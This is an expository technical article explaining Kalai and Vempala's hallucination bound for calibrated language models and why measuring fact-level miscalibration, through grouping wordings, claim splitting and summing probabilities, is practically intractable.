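# Why fact-level calibration of large language models is intractable to measure

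## Fact-level calibration and the hallucination bound that depends on it

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. This produces a base model, which further training turns into an assistant. Language models often write plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

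Proposed explanations for hallucination include errors in the training text, outdated text and models too small to hold everything they were trained on. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, added a statistical explanation that would apply even if every training document were true. A model is calibrated at the level of facts if the probabilities with which it states facts match the frequencies of those facts in real text. Kalai and Vempala proved that, under some idealised conditions, such a model must hallucinate at about the rate at which facts appear only once in its training data.

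The theorem also covers uncalibrated models, through a term that measures how far they are from calibration. Testing the theorem on a real model requires a value for that term, which Kalai and Vempala described as computationally intractable to evaluate for many models.

### From weather forecasts to facts

Calibration comes from the study of forecasting. The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considered a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast is close to 30%, and the same holds for every other forecast value. Checking this doesn't require knowing the "true" chance of rain on any particular day.

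Calibration is a weak requirement. As Dawid pointed out, a forecaster can meet it by quoting the long-run frequency of rain every day. In a town where it rains one day in four, a forecaster who says "25%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

A language model issues probabilities too, one for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). We can test these by collecting all the places where the model gave some token a 30% chance and counting how often that token came next, but the result reveals little about facts. Kalai and Vempala use an old kind of model to show why. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it, using counts from its training text. If "of" followed "the end" 60% of the time, "of" gets 60%. The model is naturally calibrated on tokens, yet its writing is close to gibberish.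 *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), includes a sentence from a trigram model of Jane Austen that contains the words "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Hallucination was never much of a problem for such models, because text like this makes hardly any claims that could be false.

A further difficulty is that the same fact can be worded in a great many ways, such as "Marie Curie was born on 7 November 1867" and "Curie's birthday is 7 November, and the year was 1867". A model spreads its probability over all of these wordings, so the probability of any one sentence can be tiny even if the model generates the fact often. Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration over pieces of information. The pieces of information that a calibrated model generates with probability about $z$ also have an average frequency of about $z$ in real text.

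### Factoids and the share of facts seen once

A factoid is a plausible piece of information that may be true or false, and it remains the same factoid however it is worded. A true factoid is a fact, and a false factoid that a model generates is a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala's running example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Predicting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful on a phone keyboard, but if a model makes up whole sentences like the one about Wilkins, nearly all of them will be false.

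The example is also arbitrary, meaning there is no rule for working out from other facts whether Wilkins ate there. A model can, however, learn to compare numbers, so 572 < 120523 is a systematic fact. Kalai and Vempala leave such facts out of their theory and see no statistical reason for models to get them wrong.

Let $Y$ be the set of all factoids of the kind under study, and let $f$ be a function that takes a document $x$ to the factoid it states. If $D_L$ is the distribution of documents in real text and $D_{LM}$ is the distribution of documents the model writes, then

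$$p(y)=\sum_{x:\,f(x)=y}D_L(x),\qquad g(y)=\sum_{x:\,f(x)=y}D_{LM}(x).$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of facts in the text that the training data come from, and $g$ is the model's distribution over factoids. Under each distribution, a factoid's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all documents that state it. The hallucination rate is $g(H)$, the total probability the model gives to the set $H$ of false factoids.

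The training data consist of $n$ documents. Facts that appear in them are seen, and all other factoids in $Y$ are unseen. The unseen set, $U$, contains some truths and far more falsehoods. The missing mass, $p(U)$, is the probability that the next fact drawn from real text is unseen.

The missing mass can be estimated from the training data, even though it concerns facts that are absent from them. Alan Turing's estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of items that occur exactly once in the sample divided by the sample size. To see why this works, suppose we remove one training example at random and treat the remaining $n-1$ as the whole sample. The removed example carries a new fact exactly when its fact occurs nowhere else, so the chance of that is the share of examples whose fact occurs once. A new draw should behave almost the same way.

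Good showed that this estimate is nearly unbiased. In 2000, McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, gave a high-probability interval for the missing mass itself. In the form that Kalai and Vempala use, the estimate is off by at most $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\eta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\eta$, whatever the distribution $p$. For a million training examples and $\eta=0.01$ that is about 0.007. Applied to facts, the estimate is the monofact rate:

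$$\widehat{MF}=\frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data}}{n}.$$

The monofact rate depends heavily on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about who ate what, and where, might state something found nowhere else. References to published articles should mostly recur, since even an uncited paper tends to appear on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. On their account, invented references are therefore not statistically necessary, and limited model capacity is a likelier cause. The theory gives a lower bound on hallucination from one source, and a model can hallucinate more than that for other reasons.

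### The definition of miscalibration

To measure how far $g$ is from being calibrated, sort the factoids into bins so that all factoids in a bin have the same probability under the model. Within each bin $B$, replace $p$ by its average, $p(B)/|B|$, where $|B|$ is the number of factoids in the bin. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between $g$ and this averaged version of $p$:

$$\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)=\frac12\sum_{B}\sum_{y\in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|}-g(y)\right|=\frac12\sum_{B}\bigl|p(B)-g(B)\bigr|.$$

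Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set, so it lies between 0 and 1. The second equality holds because $g$ is constant within each bin. (Kalai and Vempala also allow bins of merely similar $g$, and the rule for drawing those bins affects the result.)

In a hypothetical world with six factoids, a model gives A and B a probability of 0.3 each and C, D, E and F 0.1 each. In real text, A has frequency 0.5, B has 0.1 and C has 0.4, while D, E and F are false and never occur. The bin with A and B holds 0.6 of both the model's probability and the real text, and the other bin holds 0.4 of both. Miscalibration is therefore zero, but the model hallucinates 30% of the time. If A instead had frequency 0.6 and C had 0.3, the bins would hold 0.7 and 0.3 of the real text against the model's 0.6 and 0.4, and miscalibration would rise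 to 0.1.

This calculation doesn't directly depend on whether statements are true. A and B are both true although the model gives each only 0.3, and a weather forecaster whose 30% forecasts always came true would be badly calibrated. The two standards are easy to confuse. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), the first experimental study of the theorem, introduces calibration by the forecaster's standard, which compares the rating given to a group of statements with the proportion that are factual. It then uses Kalai and Vempala's formula, which compares frequencies in text and can give a different answer.

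Fact-level calibration is as weak a requirement as Dawid's. A model that gives every factoid in $Y$ the same probability has zero miscalibration, because all the factoids fall in a single bin and the averages match exactly, yet almost everything it generates is false.

### The bound

For any learning algorithm, with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the facts of the world and the draw of the training data, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

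$$g(H)\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}.$$

The monofact rate is an estimate of the missing mass. The bound subtracts miscalibration directly from this rate, so apart from the slack in the last two terms, a model can hallucinate less often than the monofact rate only if it is miscalibrated.

The term with $s$ is the sparsity term. The number $s$ expresses how rare truths are, through the condition that facts number at most $e^{-s}$ times the false factoids. At 99% confidence the term equals 300 times the ratio of facts to false factoids. For lunches, with all their combinations of people, dishes, places and dates, the ratio can be minute. For birthdays it is not. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term comes to 300/364, or 0.82, which would cancel almost any monofact rate. At 90% confidence it is still 0.08. (A later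 version of the bound, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended to prompts and "I don't know" answers, has a far smaller penalty here.)

The last term covers the sampling error in the Good-Turing estimate. It is about 0.006 with a million examples and 99% confidence, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The hallucination bound has to rest on calibration rather than log-loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises, although log-loss is much easier to compute. Log-loss measures how well a model predicts text, and Kalai and Vempala show that a model can do this well while almost never hallucinating. Any model that hallucinates can be turned into one that outputs "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise writes what the original would have written. The new model hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its log-loss is higher by at most the logarithm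 of 100, under 7 bits per document, which is small compared with the total for a long document.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A developer can lower the hallucination rate after pretraining, though the model becomes less calibrated, and Kalai and Vempala regard their result as consistent with that practice.

### Assumptions and proof

The theorem is about a simplified world:

- The training documents are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the model writes without a prompt.
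- Each document states at most one factoid.
- The training data contain only true factoids.
- False factoids far outnumber true ones.
- The facts are regular: given the training data, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text.

Kalai and Vempala chose most of these conditions to make hallucination easier to avoid. They argue that if a model must hallucinate even when its training data contain no errors, it should hallucinate at least as much when trained on real data. They admit that this may not always hold, since several facts in one document might make hallucination less likely. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that anything with non-zero probability in the source text counts as a fact here. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia lacks would therefore count as a hallucination.

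Regularity is the assumption most likely to fail. If someone eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can correctly guess tomorrow's lunch even though that fact isn't in the training data. Kalai and Vempala allow for some irregularity through a factor $r$, which compares the probability of the most likely unseen factoid with that of the average one and multiplies the sparsity term. They note that $r$ becomes prohibitively large when many people eat this predictably.

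They also prove a version without the condition on expected frequencies, but its sparsity term is larger by a factor of $n$. With a million examples and 99% confidence, false factoids would have to outnumber facts by well over 300 million to one. Das and Srivastava remove the factor of $n$ without restoring the condition, but their bound divides the missing mass by $K+1$, where $K$ is the largest number of facts the world can contain. For data with 200,000 distinct facts and a missing mass of 0.20, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate would be at most one in a million. This is enough to show that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, but it is far too small to check against a measured rate.

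In the proof, every hallucination is an unseen factoid because the training data are all true. The hallucination rate is therefore the probability $g(U)$ that the model gives to unseen factoids, minus the probability it gives to unseen truths. Calibration limits how low $g(U)$ can be. Real text puts probability $p(U)$ on unseen facts, and averaging within bins can move some of it onto seen facts in the same bin. But seen facts are so few compared with unseen factoids that the expected shift is at most $e^{-s}$. By the definition of total variation distance, $g(U)$ can fall below the averaged value by at most the miscalibration. Regularity limits the probability on unseen truths. Nothing in the training data separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, so however the model spreads its probability over $U$, the expected share that lands on truths is also at most $e^{-s}$. The two losses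 add up to at most $2e^{-s}$ on average. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average, turns this into $3e^{-s}/\eta$. The Good-Turing estimate then replaces $p(U)$ with the monofact rate.

### Two reference models

Suppose there are 1,000,000 training examples, and 200,000 of them state a fact that appears only once, so the monofact rate is 0.20. The other 800,000 examples state 100,000 different facts, which brings the total to 300,000 seen facts. Suppose also that there are a trillion unseen factoids, about a million of them true.

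A spreading model divides 0.80 of its probability equally among the seen facts and 0.20 equally among the unseen factoids. Each seen fact gets about 2.7 in a million, and each unseen factoid gets 2 in ten trillion. Since $g$ takes only two values, there are only two bins, and miscalibration is the gap between $p(U)$ and 0.20. By the Good-Turing guarantee, that gap is at most about 0.007, at 99% confidence. Only about one unseen factoid in a million is true, so the hallucination rate is just under 0.20. Kalai and Vempala use this construction to show that no substantially higher lower bound on the hallucination rate is possible in general. They also say that it is not a good language model, because it gives Einstein's birthday the same probability as one that appears in a single obituary.

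A repeating model picks a training example at random and reproduces it. It never hallucinates, because every training example is true. But it gives zero probability to the bin that contains all the unseen factoids, while about 0.20 of real text falls in that bin, so its miscalibration is at least about 0.20.

| | Spreading model | Repeating model |
|---|---|---|
| Monofact rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability on unseen factoids | 0.20 | 0 |
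| Miscalibration | at most about 0.007 | at least about 0.20 |
| Floor from the bound, at 99% confidence | about 0.186 | no floor above zero |
| Actual hallucination rate | just under 0.20 | 0 |

The bound holds for both models and is nearly exact for the spreading model. Pretraining discourages the repeating model, because log-loss is infinite when a model gives zero probability to text that occurs. A real base model therefore has to put some probability on unseen factoids. The monofact rate is the same for both models in the table, so it doesn't determine how much probability a model puts there, or how much it must hallucinate as a result.

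### What a measurer has to obtain

Testing the hallucination bound requires a separate measurement of miscalibration. Suppose a model has a monofact rate of 0.20 and a hallucination rate of 0.05. The theorem then implies that its miscalibration is about 0.15 or more, and only a separate measurement could contradict this. If one did, the theorem's assumptions would not fit the model or its data.

Kalai and Vempala define calibration independently of wording, which they describe as both an advantage and a disadvantage. Because there are exponentially many ways to describe a fact, it "may be intractable to measure calibration rates", though experiments may be easier in synthetic settings where facts have canonical descriptions. They repeat the point more firmly in their section on limitations, where they apply it to "many models". They do not prove that every method of computing or approximating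 miscalibration must be slow, so the remark is best read as a judgement about the obvious method, which is to add up the probability of every wording. The sum may still be easy for some models or kinds of fact, and some estimates may avoid it.

Miao and Kearns also note that miscalibration depends on $p$, which is usually unobserved outside controlled experiments. More computing power would not remove this obstacle.

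To test the bound on a given model, a measurer needs the following, in this order:

1. A rule that decides which factoid a text states, so that different wordings of one fact count together and different facts stay apart.
2. The probability $g(y)$ that the model gives to a factoid, summed over all its wordings.
3. The share of the model's output and the share of real text that fall in each bin. The individual values $p(y)$ are unnecessary, but every factoid drawn from real text needs its own $g(y)$ before it can go into a bin.
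4. The miscalibration, computed from the differences between those shares.
5. The monofact rate, counted over the whole of the training data with the rule from step 1.
6. The hallucination rate, which requires someone or something to check whether the generated factoids are true.
7. An estimate of how many false factoids there are for each fact, and some reason to believe that the facts are close to regular.

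## Deciding what counts as one fact

The first step is to choose a set of factoids and a function $f$ that assigns every text to one of them, or to a special empty class if the text states no factoid of the chosen kind. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar function for questions and answers, called a collapsing function. It maps a question and a generated answer to one of $K$ classes, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.

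A model's calibration is always relative to a collapsing function, which sorts answers into classes. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a model may be calibrated under one such function and not under another. Any function works mathematically, even one that sorts answers by their first letter. But for the classes to be facts, the function has to group texts exactly when they mean the same thing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that this relation has to be symmetric and also transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Otherwise, the texts don't fall into separate classes.

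### One set of answers, four groupings

Suppose a person's birthday is 3 March and we ask a model for it 100 times. The model answers 3 May 25 times, 3 March and 9 July 20 times each, 25 June 15 times, and 14 March and 30 November 10 times each. A collapsing function, which maps each answer to its meaning, could keep the whole date, only the month, or only the season. Semantic confidence is the share of answers with the most common meaning, and accuracy on a single question is whether that meaning is correct.

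| Grouping | Most common answer | Semantic confidence | Right? | Hallucination rate | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3 May | 25% | no | 80% | 0.60 |
| Month | March | 30% | yes | 70% | 0.70 |
| Season, spring starting on 1 March | spring | 55% | yes | 45% | 0.45 |
| Season, spring starting at the equinox | summer | 35% | no | 70% | 0.70 |

The last column shows miscalibration under Kalai and Vempala's formula, applied to this person alone and assuming that real text always gives the correct date. It rises from day to month and then falls. When dates are grouped by day, the model happens to give 3 March and 9 July the same probability, so they share a bin, which lowers miscalibration from 0.80 to 0.60.

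Vaguer answers are usually easier to get right. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) rewrote a model's answers to be less specific, and a model with 7 billion parameters then beat the much larger GPT-4o on factual accuracy on a difficult set of questions. But a coarser grouping can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, as the last row of the table shows. The last two rows differ only in the date on which spring begins.

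Granularity affects the rest of the bound too. The sparsity term at 99% confidence, which was 0.82 for whole dates, is about 27 for months, because there are only 11 wrong months for each right one. For seasons it is 100. Subtracting a term that large makes the lower bound on the hallucination rate negative, so the bound gives no information at those levels. Finer facts also raise the monofact rate. Ten documents about ten different lunches that Alexa Wilkins ate at Salumeria contribute ten monofacts if each fact includes the date and the dish, and none if it includes only the restaurant.

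### Fixed formats and short answers

The simplest collapsing function uses a canonical format, which allows only one way to write each fact. For example, a birthday must be written as DD-MM. Two texts then state the same fact if and only if their strings match, so nobody has to judge meaning.

Ordinary text has no fixed format, and models don't always follow one when asked. Nakkiran and colleagues prompted models to answer maths questions with only a word, phrase or number, but some, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning anyway. The researchers dropped answers with more than about 15 characters before the first line break. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means they measured only part of what those models generate.

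When answers are longer, a program can extract the final answer with fixed rules, convert it to lower case and strip the spaces. This takes almost no compute, and anyone can repeat it exactly. It works well for numbers, but it counts paraphrased names such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" as different answers. Counting shared words doesn't solve this problem. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which score zero because they share no words, although the paper treats their meaning as identical. They would not mean the same thing in answer to a question about present-day borders, so a collapsing function, which groups equivalent answers, needs the question as input as well as the answers.

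### Grouping by another language model

For trivia questions answered in full sentences, Nakkiran and colleagues have a language model extract a short answer from each response. The same model then judges whether two short answers mean the same thing. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, which checks whether each answer entails the other, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is. "3 March" entails "March", but "March" does not entail "3 March", so this method counts them as different answers.

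Unlike fixed rules, these methods can handle free wording, but a judge's verdicts may not be transitive. It might accept "around 1900" and "1905" as the same answer, and "1905" and "around 1910", but reject "around 1900" and "around 1910". The usual procedure assigns answers to classes greedily, one at a time. If it compares each new answer with the first member of a class, all three answers end up together when "1905" comes first, but not when "around 1900" does. Jiang and colleagues found entailment-based clusters noisy and too sensitive to surface wording, so they had a language model list the distinct answers in a single call instead.

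*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that splitting one answer into two classes lowers the measured confidence, and merging two different answers raises it. The error rate depends heavily on the material. The same paper cites audits in which model-based clustering was about 94% accurate on short factual questions, with most of the errors on wordy refusals. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), an audit of 200 pairs of answers merged by a small entailment model found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

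Other studies are less encouraging:

- *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had two experts score 100 lists of five answers by how the answers grouped in meaning. A model judge gave exactly the experts' agreed score on 66 lists and came within one point on 91.
- *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested an entailment judge on pairs of texts built to be equivalent, 70 at each level of compression. The judge missed 2.9% of the pairs at the mildest level, 28.6% at the next and 50% at the third. Terse notes and tables in a training corpus could cause similar trouble.
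- *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 language models with human labels on entailment. Agreement ranged from 59.7% to 72.0% on one standard dataset, MNLI, and from 71.2% to 85.3% on another, SNLI.

Adding more judges may not help much. On MNLI, a majority vote of all 32 models agreed with the human labels 68.6% of the time, less often than the best single model did. All 32 disagreed with the human label on the same 38 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

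There is some evidence that the choice of judge matters little for other purposes. When *Anchor and Check* replaced exact string matching with an entailment model, methods for spotting wrong answers did 1.1 to 2.6 points worse on the two affected tasks, and comparisons between methods across all tasks moved by at most 0.4 points. But those scores depend only on whether wrong answers rank as more uncertain than right ones, while calibration depends on the probabilities themselves. A collapsing function that preserves the ranking can therefore still give a wrong estimate of miscalibration.

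More seriously, many of these audits cover a handful of answers to one question, whereas the bound requires a single rule for the whole set of factoids. A set of 300,000 seen facts contains about 45 billion pairs, so a judge that wrongly merged one pair in a million would make 45,000 wrong merges. In practice, researchers would compare only facts about the same person or thing, but they would then need another rule to decide when two names refer to the same one.

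### Splitting a long text into claims

Kalai and Vempala assume at most one factoid per document, but a biography contains dozens. Researchers usually handle this by having a language model split the text into separate claims and treating each claim as a factoid. They can then use long texts, and they no longer have to count a half-right text as wholly right or wrong. Splitting the text also changes what a calibration study finds. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, report poorer calibration for separate claims than for whole responses.

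The number of claims extracted from a text depends on the method used to split it. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three methods on the same texts, using the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-397B. RefChecker writes each claim as a triple of subject, relation and object. VeriScore writes each claim as a sentence that keeps its context. The paper's own method, also called TriQua, uses triples with optional qualifiers such as a date. The last column of the table gives the share of extracted claims that the source text supports, according to two model judges.

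| Method | Claims from 157 biographies | Claims from 200 long answers on varied topics | Supported by the source text (long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 3,253 | 5,198 | 91–93% |
| VeriScore | 3,567 | 10,686 | 96–97% |
| TriQua | 3,565 | 10,032 | 98–99% |

The three methods nearly agree on biographies, but VeriScore finds twice as many claims as RefChecker on the more abstract answers. Counting each qualifier separately raises TriQua's total to 15,216 before repeats are removed. The judges are also an unreliable standard, because when the same two models looked for misused qualifiers, their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.4 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect).

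Liu and colleagues illustrate the choice of unit with a statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, not counting its overseas departments. If a model gets only the year wrong, VeriScore counts the whole statement as one false claim, and the hallucination rate is 100%. TriQua counts the population, the year and the exclusion separately, so one of three units is false and the rate is 33%. Splitting further doesn't always help, because "France has a population of 64.5 million" has no definite truth value without a date. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between claims that are minimal and claims that make sense on their own, and concludes that neither extreme is ideal.

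Splitters also make plain mistakes. *CREDENCE* (2026) documents one that dropped the number from "1,000 years", which changed the claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that statements with several parts were left unsplit and a checking model accepted them on partial evidence. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns, using the example of a birth date, that a splitter can even correct an error in the text, producing a true claim from a false statement.

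Estimates of how often such mistakes occur range from almost never to most of the time. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated its source, 13 made no sense without their context, and the splitter had left out three others. *MedScore* (2025) found that 81.3% of claims were faulty when FActScore, a splitter designed for biographies, processed a chatbot's medical answers. That figure comes from three responses and uses a different definition of a faulty claim, so the two studies don't contradict each other. They suggest that a splitter should be checked again on each kind of text.

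Even a single splitter can split the same response differently on different runs. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half. When the splits vary, $f$ isn't a fixed function, and part of any measured difference between $g$ and $p$ is noise from the splitter.

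This may be tolerable for broad comparisons. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, scored summaries with four claim-splitting methods. Human summaries scored higher on factuality than those of five language models under all four methods, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, but no single model came first under all four. Miscalibration enters the bound as an absolute number, though, so an error as large as those gaps could decide whether the bound appears to hold.

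Splitting text into claims also distorts the count of monofacts. The Good-Turing guarantee assumes independent draws, but claims from one document come together, about 23 per biography with VeriScore. The same fact may also be extracted more than once. From a sentence about two trophies that the footballer Ronaldo won at Corinthians, TriQua may extract two copies of the fact that he played for the club. Unless the measurer removes the duplicates, such a fact won't count as a monofact even if only one document states it.

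### Overlapping and disputed facts

Even a perfect judge of meaning would still have to decide how to count facts that imply other facts. In Kalai and Vempala's example, if Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, then Wilkins has eaten at Salumeria at some point. Counting both facts would give a document that states the first one two factoids, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. If only the most specific fact counts, a model that often writes the vaguer sentence will look miscalibrated wherever real text gives the details, even if it never writes anything false.

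Overlap also breaks the regularity assumption. When the training data contains the lunch fact but not the vaguer fact it implies, the vaguer fact is unseen yet certain to be true. If one unseen factoid is certain and the average one has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, the irregularity factor $r$ is at least a million. This cancels the effect of having a million falsehoods for every truth, and the bound is vacuous again. One fix is to remove every factoid that follows from another, which is easy for birthdays but hard for free text.

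Kalai and Vempala also concede that truth isn't always clear-cut. A model asked when Brexit happened might answer 2016, the year of the referendum, or 2020, the year the United Kingdom left the European Union, and both answers are defensible. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, two authors independently labelled 300 claims extracted by VeriScore. They agreed on 78%, and both considered 24 not to be claims at all. The choice of evidence also mattered. For biographies, passages from the person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that a web search had supported. Since VeriScore counts a true claim without evidence as false, a narrower source makes the hallucination rate look higher.

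### What a smaller set leaves out

Most of these difficulties shrink if calibration is measured only on facts that are easy to separate and check. Kalai and Vempala suggest a similar approach for references, leaving authors' middle names and other small variations out of $Y$ so that fewer citations are neither clearly true nor clearly false. The result then holds only for the facts that remain, since a model could be well calibrated on birthdays but badly calibrated on what people ate for lunch.

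A narrow set of facts also weakens the bound. Suppose one document in 10,000 states a birthday and all the others go to the empty class. The monofact rate can then be at most 0.0001, while the sampling term for a million documents is about 0.006. Using only the 100 documents that state a birthday allows a monofact rate of up to 1, but the sampling term grows to 0.62. Kalai and Vempala also give a bound for several types of fact, in which a document can state one fact of each type, and each type has its own monofact rate and miscalibration. With $k$ types the sparsity term is $k$ times as large, and a document with two birthdays still violates the limit of one fact per type.

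The facts that are easiest to write in a fixed format can also be the least useful for the bound. Birthdays, for example, have a simple standard format but too few false versions. There are enough false versions of what someone ate for lunch, but people describe lunches in many different ways. A record with fixed fields for person, dish, place and date would combine a standard format with enough false versions, but people rarely write about lunch in that form.

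## Computing the probability a model gives to a fact

A collapsing function determines which texts state a given factoid $y$, and $g(y)$ is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to those texts. Each probability is easy to compute, but there are usually far too many texts to sum over.

### From one text to all of them

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a text $x$ with the tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ is a product:

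$$D_{LM}(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}D_{LM}(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

The probability that a model writes a given text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, given the tokens before it. If the five tokens of a short text have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the model writes that text about 4% of the time. A single pass of the model over the text gives all five probabilities. The last token must be the end-of-text marker. Otherwise, the product is only the probability that a text begins this way, and a text that begins "Marie Curie was born on 8 November" might go on to say that this date is a common mistake.

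The number of texts that can state a fact grows very quickly with length. A sentence with ten places that each allow three expressions has 59,049 wordings. In Kalai and Vempala's definition, $x$ is a whole document, so each wording can also appear with any amount of surrounding text that states no other factoid. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ texts of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the ones that state a particular fact.

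A program can take a shortcut when computing the chance that a simple model writes a fixed phrase. In a trigram model, the probabilities for the next word depend only on the last two words. The program can therefore merge beginnings that end in the same two words and have reached the same stage of the phrase, keeping one running total for each group. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each prediction can depend on everything written so far. Even two beginnings with the same meaning generally lead to different probabilities, so the program can't merge them.

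### A small case in which the exact sum is hard

Suppose a model writes $n$ random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 whatever came before. Every string of $n$ bits then has probability $2^{-n}$. Let the collapsing function check a logical formula $\varphi$ with $n$ true-or-false variables. It treats each bit as the value of one variable and maps the string to the factoid "satisfied" if those values make the formula true. The probability of that factoid is

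$$g(\text{satisfied})=\frac{\#\varphi}{2^n},$$

where $\#\varphi$ is the number of strings that satisfy the formula.

For example, the formula "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $c$) and (not $b$ or not $c$)" has three variables. Of the eight possible strings, only 101 and 010 satisfy it, so $g$ is 0.25. With 100 variables, there would be about $10^{30}$ strings to check.

Every string has the same known probability, and checking one string against the formula is quick. But multiplying $g$ by $2^n$ gives $\#\varphi$, so any method that computes $g$ exactly also counts the formula's solutions. Counting these solutions is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It is #P-hard even for 3-SAT formulas, in which each bracket contains at most three variables.

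Even determining whether $g$ is zero is NP-hard, because it means deciding whether the formula has a solution. Producing an estimate guaranteed to lie within 10% of $g$ is also NP-hard, because such an estimate is zero exactly when $g$ is zero.

Estimating $g$ to within a fixed additive error is much easier. We can run the model many times and record how often the formula comes out true. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 runs bring the estimate within 0.01 of $g$ with 95% confidence, however many variables there are. But if a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, the estimate will almost certainly be zero. This is well within 0.01 of the true value, but it doesn't distinguish a very rare output from an impossible one. Individual facts are rare in a large corpus, so estimates of their probabilities have the same problem.

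The argument concerns the worst case. It shows that a method that was fast for every model and every collapsing function would also solve the NP-hard problems quickly. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, since P versus NP is still open. Many formulas are also easy, such as one with a single bracket. A particular trained model with a rule for recognising birthdays is one fixed case, and the argument does not show that this case is hard. The argument therefore supports Kalai and Vempala's remark about intractability but does not prove it for any real model.

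### Splitting one string into tokens

Even with a canonical format, such as DD-MM for birthdays, the sum strictly has more than one term, because a model can produce the same string from different token sequences. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The string "cab" then has four splits: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. Software normally scores only the default split.

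The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the string. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates that its own abstract has more than $10^{267}$ splits under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. The paper proves that finding the most likely split is NP-complete and that computing the total probability over all splits is #P-hard.

The proof by Geh and colleagues also starts from a logical formula, but it builds the formula into the model. The collapsing function, which contained the formula in the example with random bits, just joins the tokens together here. The string repeats "abc" once for each variable, and the vocabulary allows each "abc" to be split only as a/bc, which stands for true, or ab/c, which stands for false. The string then has one "d" for each bracket of the formula. The model gives each "d" a probability of 0.9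 if the earlier splits satisfy its bracket and a much lower one if they don't. The total probability of the string therefore depends on how many assignments satisfy the formula.

The proof assumes that for any choice of next-token probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, some language model has them. So it is again a worst-case result, about a model that someone could construct. In the models that Geh and colleagues tested, the default split usually had nearly all the probability. For short strings, its probability was practically equal to the exact total. For longer strings, they had to estimate the total, and the estimate was never meaningfully higher than the default split's probability.

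Chirkova and colleagues measured the gap in OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM on sequences of 800 tokens. They used importance sampling, which draws splits from a convenient distribution and weights them to correct for that choice. Counting the other splits improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5% in most cases. The largest improvement was about 2%, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches.

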